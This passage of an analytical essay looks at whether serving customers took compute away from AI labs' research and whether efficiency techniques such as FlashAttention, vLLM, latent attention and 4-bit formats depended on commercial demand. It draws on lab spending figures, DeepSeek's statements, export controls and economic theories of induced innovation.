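| OpenAI, 2025 | $9 billion | $7 billion | 44% | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | $53 million |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | $27 million |

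These figures give an upper bound on how much computing power serving took from research. If OpenAI had moved every serving chip to research, its research computing would have been 1.4 times as large in 2024 and 1.8 times as large in 2025. Its total computing power was growing about fourfold a year, so even the 2025 increase equals only five months of growth. The same shift would have made Anthropic's research computing 1.7 times as large.

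If labs used fewer chips to serve customers, they would not necessarily use the extra chips to train a bigger model. Denain and Wu estimate that only about $500 million of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went into the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final training runs made up 23% of research computing at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Experiments therefore compete with large training runs for chips at least as much as serving customers does.

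Serving and training compete for chips more sharply over a few months than over a year, because a company can't get more chips at short notice. You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 and probably more. Transformer concludes that such a run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. You calls that "pretty irresponsible", since the company also needed them for customers and experiments. This is the best evidence that serving delayed a larger model, although the lack of enough chips in any one place was also an obstacle.

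Staff are harder to divide between serving and new models. MiniMax spent $48 million on its employees in the first nine months of 2025 and Z.ai spent $72 million in six months, but neither figure is broken down that way. Some work also serves both purposes, since engineers use vLLM and SGLang to generate both customers' answers and rollouts.

### What customers pay for

But customers bring in more than they cost to serve. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 exceeded its serving costs by $1.8 billion, enough to cover 44% of its research computing. With the same investment but no customers, it would have had $1.8 billion less for research and everything else. The cost of sales staff and support reduces this figure. But investors put money in largely because they expect sales to grow, so the full contribution of having customers is probably larger.

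At the Chinese companies, revenue after serving costs covered only about a tenth of spending on research computing. Investors' expectations mattered much more to these companies than sales did.

Sales have since grown quickly. By Epoch AI's account, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its spending on computing was set to double from about $3 billion that quarter to $6 billion the next. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $100 billion. There is no public breakdown of 2026 spending between research and serving, so it isn't known whether serving's share has kept rising.

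Anthropic also agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025. xAI had built Colossus 1 for its own models, but Anthropic's customers made the chips worth more to Anthropic than to xAI. In this case at least, having customers helped Anthropic compete for chips.

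Efficiency work can also free computing capacity for research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing could do about 1.8 times as much agent work. A lab whose traffic had stayed the same could have moved over 40% of its serving capacity to research. But demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, so most of the freed capacity probably went to new customers, whose payments labs can also use to buy chips.

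The last part of the reply is that a lab doesn't have to sell its largest model. It can train one for its own use, distil it into a smaller model and sell that, as Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably did with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Serving costs then limit what customers get without limiting what the lab builds. This makes sense only if the lab has other uses for the large model, because training it just to distil it into one smaller model wastes compute. One such use is research, but a large model that is slow and expensive to run would be a problem for the lab's own staff too, because they use models heavily. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling about every month.

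### Evidence that could settle it

If serving customers mainly takes computing away from research, research computing should fall when demand jumps and stay lower than it would otherwise have been. If customers mainly provide funding, research computing should dip at most briefly and then grow faster. OpenAI's yearly figures fit the funding explanation better, since its research computing rose by 80% in 2025 even as serving took a larger share. But investors could have paid for that growth regardless of customer revenue. Monthly figures for how a lab divides its chips between research and serving, before and after an unexpected surge in demand, would be much more informative.

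The Information reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had more than halved its cost of inference. A record of how OpenAI used the freed chips would show whether such savings go to research or to serving more users. The sizes of the models that labs train but don't sell would also be useful evidence. If the largest of these are no bigger than the models labs sell, then either serving costs limit the size of research models too, or researchers have no use for larger ones.

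The answer may also change with the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped labs used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so a lab with growing revenue could still outbid other users, even though rental prices rose by about 30% in the following months. The labs will have fewer users left to outbid if they keep growing faster than the industry. In Epoch AI's example, two companies that start with 20% of the world's computing and grow by a third more than everyone else each year would have about 80% within five years. More revenue would then buy few extra chips, and serving would compete with research much more directly than it has so far.

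## Would the same advances have come without customers?

Whether labs that sold nothing would have come up with the same inventions depends partly on an old question in economics.

### Does scarcity lead to invention?

The British economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when one input to production becomes relatively expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. H. J. Habakkuk later used a similar idea to explain why American industry adopted machines faster than British industry in the 19th century, arguing that workers were scarcer in America. On this view, an engineer with too few chips has the same reason to save computation whether the shortage comes from customer demand, an export ban or a small research grant.

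Daron Acemoglu found that scarcity can also have the opposite effect. His *Directed Technical Change* describes a price effect, which encourages inventions that use scarce inputs, and a market size effect, which encourages inventions that use abundant ones. In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, Acemoglu (2009) shows that a shortage of workers speeds up technical progress if better technology makes an additional worker less valuable, and slows it down if better technology makes an additional worker more valuable.

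Suppose engineers can make every chip do 10% more work. A company with 100,000 chips gains the equivalent of 10,000 chips, while a lab with 10,000 gains only 1,000. If both sell tokens at the same fixed price, the larger company has ten times as much reason to pay for the work. If both only want to train a better model, the smaller lab benefits more, because additional compute has diminishing returns. By DeepMind's formula for a model's loss, a lab with a tenth of the training compute lowers its loss about 1.4 times as much from the same 10% improvement. Scarcity therefore encourages efficient training only slightly, while a large business gives a company a much stronger reason to make serving efficient.

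### DeepSeek's founder on money and chips

For a long time, DeepSeek came closest to being a leading lab without commercial pressure. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, which provided all its funding. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said the goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI) and selling access to models was incidental. DeepSeek studied new model designs to get more ability from limited resources, and its prices fell partly because those designs were cheaper to run. Liang said the company's problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China, and that money had never been a problem.

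His account of latent attention fits this picture. A young researcher had summarised how attention methods were evolving and thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months making it work. The idea seems to have come from curiosity, but curiosity doesn't explain the decision to put a team on it as well. A smaller cache mainly makes answers cheaper, and in early 2024 DeepSeek wasn't yet training models on very long reasoning, which would have been another reason to want one. Somebody at DeepSeek probably cared about the cost of inference, even if profit wasn't the reason.

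Liang has since given a more commercial account, if a leaked transcript is genuine. 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), published remarks attributed to him from a meeting with investors that May. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, says DeepSeek hasn't confirmed them. Huxiu warns that speech-recognition software produced the text, so names and numbers may be wrong. According to the transcript, DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its servers in ten months, which Liang calls a reasonable profit, well short of the maximum. At that rate, a server that lasts three years would bring in 3.6 times its price.

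Another summary of the meeting, 凤凰网 (Ifeng)'s *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), gives both motives. Liang says that large companies can solve problems by adding resources, while DeepSeek puts cost efficiency first because more efficient computation lets it train a larger model on the chips it has. But he also ranks cost first among the factors that will decide competition between frontier models, saying that if two models are equally good, the company that can serve its model more cheaply wins. Both motives call for the same work, so DeepSeek's behaviour can't show which mattered more.

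A founder who wants to recruit researchers also has a reason to say that curiosity drives the company. DeepSeek is also losing its independence from investors. *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林 [Lin], 2026) reports that DeepSeek raised over 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round in June 2026, with Tencent among the investors, and plans to list its shares in 2027.

### The chips China couldn't buy

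The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), DeepSeek's V3 and R1 relied on H800s, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market to comply with the rules. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how DeepSeek made up for the H800's limited bandwidth with better ways of dividing work between chips.

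Some of this work produced only temporary workarounds. DeepSeek-V3 limited how many machines could hold the experts for each token, which reduced traffic between machines. *DeepSeek-V4* removed that limit and reorganised how the model is spread across the chips.

Hardware also influenced the choice of number formats. Moonshot used 4-bit integers for Kimi K2 Thinking, although NVIDIA's newest chips, Blackwell, have circuits for 4-bit floating point. *INT4 vs FP4* (2025) infers from the export rules that neither Moonshot nor its customers had Blackwell chips. When LMSYS reproduced the method, it chose integers because older chips supported them better and the software was mature.

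The choice of 4-bit integers is expensive for anyone who does own Blackwell chips. SemiAnalysis's *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · B200 · Precision Comparison* puts the cost of serving later Kimi models on them at $1.57 per million tokens with 4-bit integers and $0.51 with 4-bit floating point, at the same speed per user. It is less clear whether integers make the model worse. *INT4 vs FP4* calls floating point superior, but a reader who tested both on a small model got mixed results.

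*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains that DeepSeek chose a common 4-bit standard so that as many kinds of chips as possible could run the model, although other formats were more accurate in its tests. It could use a more accurate format for the main cache, because the chip converts those numbers back before computing with them. A lab that ran its models only on its own machines would have had less reason to accept the lower accuracy.

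Commentators disagree about whether the export controls increased innovation overall. A Brookings article on DeepSeek and the controls argues that scarcity fosters innovation and that the controls led Chinese companies to develop very efficient training methods. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argues that efficiency gains are a normal part of AI development, since American companies also try to get the most out of fixed budgets, and that a shortage of compute holds labs back as well.

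Liang's 2024 estimate supports RAND. He thought the best Chinese labs needed twice as much compute as the world's best to get the same result because their model designs and training were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. By his estimate, labs with more chips were about four times as efficient, the opposite of what a simple scarcity theory predicts. One reason may be that they could run more experiments. DeepSeek has since narrowed the gap but hasn't taken the lead. It puts V4-Pro about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning.

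*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found higher research spending and more patent filings among those affected by export controls. This is weak evidence about AI labs, because a Chinese chipmaker may gain customers at home when foreign chips become unavailable, whereas an AI lab just loses a supplier.

### Working with university budgets

Universities have few chips and usually no customers, yet they produced two of the most widely used efficiency methods. The serving engine vLLM came from Berkeley, and Tri Dao and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published FlashAttention in 2022.

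Labs would have wanted FlashAttention even without customers, because it helps with training. Ordinary attention software computes a score for every pair of tokens and writes the whole table of scores to the chip's main memory. With 8,192 tokens, the table has 67 million entries for each head, or 134 MB at two bytes each. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough for the chip's fast internal memory and keeps running totals, so it never has to store the whole table. The result is the same apart from rounding. FlashAttention helps most in training and prefill, which handle many tokens at once, and less in decode, where each new token adds only one row to the table.

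It also took little computation to develop. Barnett estimates that the published experiments used hardware about as fast as two and a half H100s. Half of the 36 innovations in that study could have been developed with eight H100s or fewer, and a quarter needed hardly any computation to test, often because they only did the same arithmetic more efficiently. But the computing power used in such experiments has roughly doubled each year. If that continues, the typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028, more than most universities have.

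The Berkeley team's work depended more on commercial products, because it addressed a problem that chatbot companies had. The researchers had no customers, but they might not have chosen this problem without those companies' customers.

### When a lab is its own customer

A lab that trains models by reinforcement learning has to generate large amounts of text whether or not it sells any. If it spends as much chip time on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, and rollouts take 80% of the reinforcement learning time, then it spends 40% of its total training time generating tokens. This is about the share of computing that OpenAI and Anthropic spent on serving customers in 2025. If reinforcement learning takes only a tenth as much time as pretraining, generating tokens takes 7% of total training time.

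The pressure from rollouts therefore became strong only when labs greatly expanded reinforcement learning. ChatGPT created a mass market for chatbots in late 2022, nearly two years before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Grouped-query attention, vLLM and latent attention all came out between those two releases. Labs without customers would probably have needed similar methods eventually, but customers may have brought some of them forward by a year or two. That is a guess from the order of events, and it doesn't account for multi-query attention, which Shazeer published in 2019, before ChatGPT.

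DeepSeek's recent reports cite both research and serving as reasons to make models more efficient. *DeepSeek-V4* presents more efficient attention as a way to let models think for longer and take on longer tasks. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro does 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and needs a cache 10% the size. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, by contrast, gives the cost of serving agents with long contexts as the reason for its 4-bit cache.

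A lab's own agents add to its demand. If 1,000 researchers each run ten agents, the lab has 10,000 streams of text to generate at once. By Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6, that is enough to fill at least 11 racks of 72 chips. Large mixture-of-experts models need big batches to be cheap to serve, and a lab of this size could fill those batches without customers.

### Crowds, habits and rivals

Products still generate far more traffic. If those 10,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second all day, they would produce 43 billion tokens. That is about 0.03% of China's daily traffic in March 2026, although the Chinese figure also includes prompts. At the scale of a popular product, a small saving per token can pay for a large engineering team, which is Acemoglu's market size effect. A research lab without customers would probably still make the big improvements, but might skip many of the small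 ones.

Customers also show engineers how people use a model. Character.AI built its servers to keep old caches because its users' conversations turned out to be long. In April 2026, DeepSeek cut the price of input already in its cache to a tenth. Quartz (2026), citing The Next Web, describes the cut as aimed at users who repeatedly send much the same text, as most agents do. A lab's own coding agents also do this, so the lab would have discovered this pattern without customers, but it would have learned much less about long, casual conversations.

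Competition between sellers has a less certain effect on technique. When DeepSeek released V2 in 2024 at about a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's inference cost, ByteDance cut the price of its flagship model to match, and other large Chinese companies followed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said these competitors' costs were much higher than DeepSeek's and that they were selling at a loss. So the price war at first lowered what customers paid but not the cost of producing answers, though such losses give a company a strong reason to become more efficient.

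A seller that runs short of chips can also raise its prices. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic had raised prices and limited use to cope with surging demand. According to Geo News (2026), DeepSeek at first charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash because it lacked high-end computing capacity. DeepSeek later made a 75% discount permanent. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* reports that some cloud providers, meanwhile, were raising prices by as much as 463%. Researchers with a fixed allowance of chips can't respond to a shortage by raising prices. They have to wait, drop experiments or make the software faster, so the same shortage may push engineers harder in a lab than in a business.

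### A government project without customers

Some proposals would have a government build AGI outside the market. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Its argument was about speed, and it wanted multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in 2025 that rivals would respond to such a project and might sabotage it. This security objection would apply however efficient the project was.

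The history of efficiency work supports arguments on both sides. In the project's favour, it could start with vLLM, FlashAttention and everything else that labs have published. Its rollouts and agents would give it large batches and a reason to make inference cheaper. The government could also make efficiency an explicit goal. In a 2026 article for Brookings, Kyle Chan attributes Chinese labs' interest in efficiency to Beijing's policy priorities as well as to limited compute and capital.

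The project would be at a disadvantage because it would lose contact with customers and would learn about rivals' unpublished methods only by hiring their staff. Contractors' incentive to save would also depend on their contracts. They would have little reason to save if the government paid their costs plus a fee, but if it gave them a fixed number of chips, any saving would let them do more research.

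If the project took over a company like OpenAI or Anthropic and stopped serving customers, it would have roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times as much computing for research, based on 2025 figures. If competitors then found a method that doubled the speed of their rollouts and the project did not, its reinforcement learning would take about 1.67 times as long as theirs on the same chips, assuming rollouts take up 80% of the time. The extra chips would just make up for that. If competitors' rollouts became four times faster, the project's reinforcement learning would take about 2.5 times as long on the same chips, and it would fall behind in reinforcement learning, though not in pretraining. Stopping service would therefore help at first but could hurt later. The government would also have to replace the revenue from customers.

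### Which techniques needed customers most?

Mixture-of-experts looks least dependent on customers. Low-precision training and FlashAttention are similar, although work on serving contributed some of the methods behind 4-bit training. Smaller caches, speculative decoding and serving engines look moderately dependent on them, because developers needed these techniques to serve customers before they needed them for reinforcement learning.

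Distilling a large model into a small one seems to depend most on having customers. Its inventors had products and small devices in mind. A lab that only wanted the best model would have less use for a weaker copy, though it might still want one for cheap experiments or for drafting tokens. Merging specialist models depends less on customers, since a lab without any would want that too.

The case that mixture-of-experts would have come without customers is fairly strong, because it rests on stated motives and measured gains in training. It is much less certain when a lab without customers would have developed smaller caches or better serving software. No leading lab has worked without customers since ChatGPT appeared, so none can serve as a comparison. DeepSeek sold access to its models and built on methods from Google, which had products of its own.

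Even if distillation, mixture-of-experts, low precision, smaller caches and serving software had all clearly turned out not to need customers, five cases would prove little. If 45% of such techniques did need customers, there would still be a 5% chance of picking five that didn't. That calculation also assumes the cases are independent, but the same few companies and researchers worked on several of these techniques and read one another's papers.
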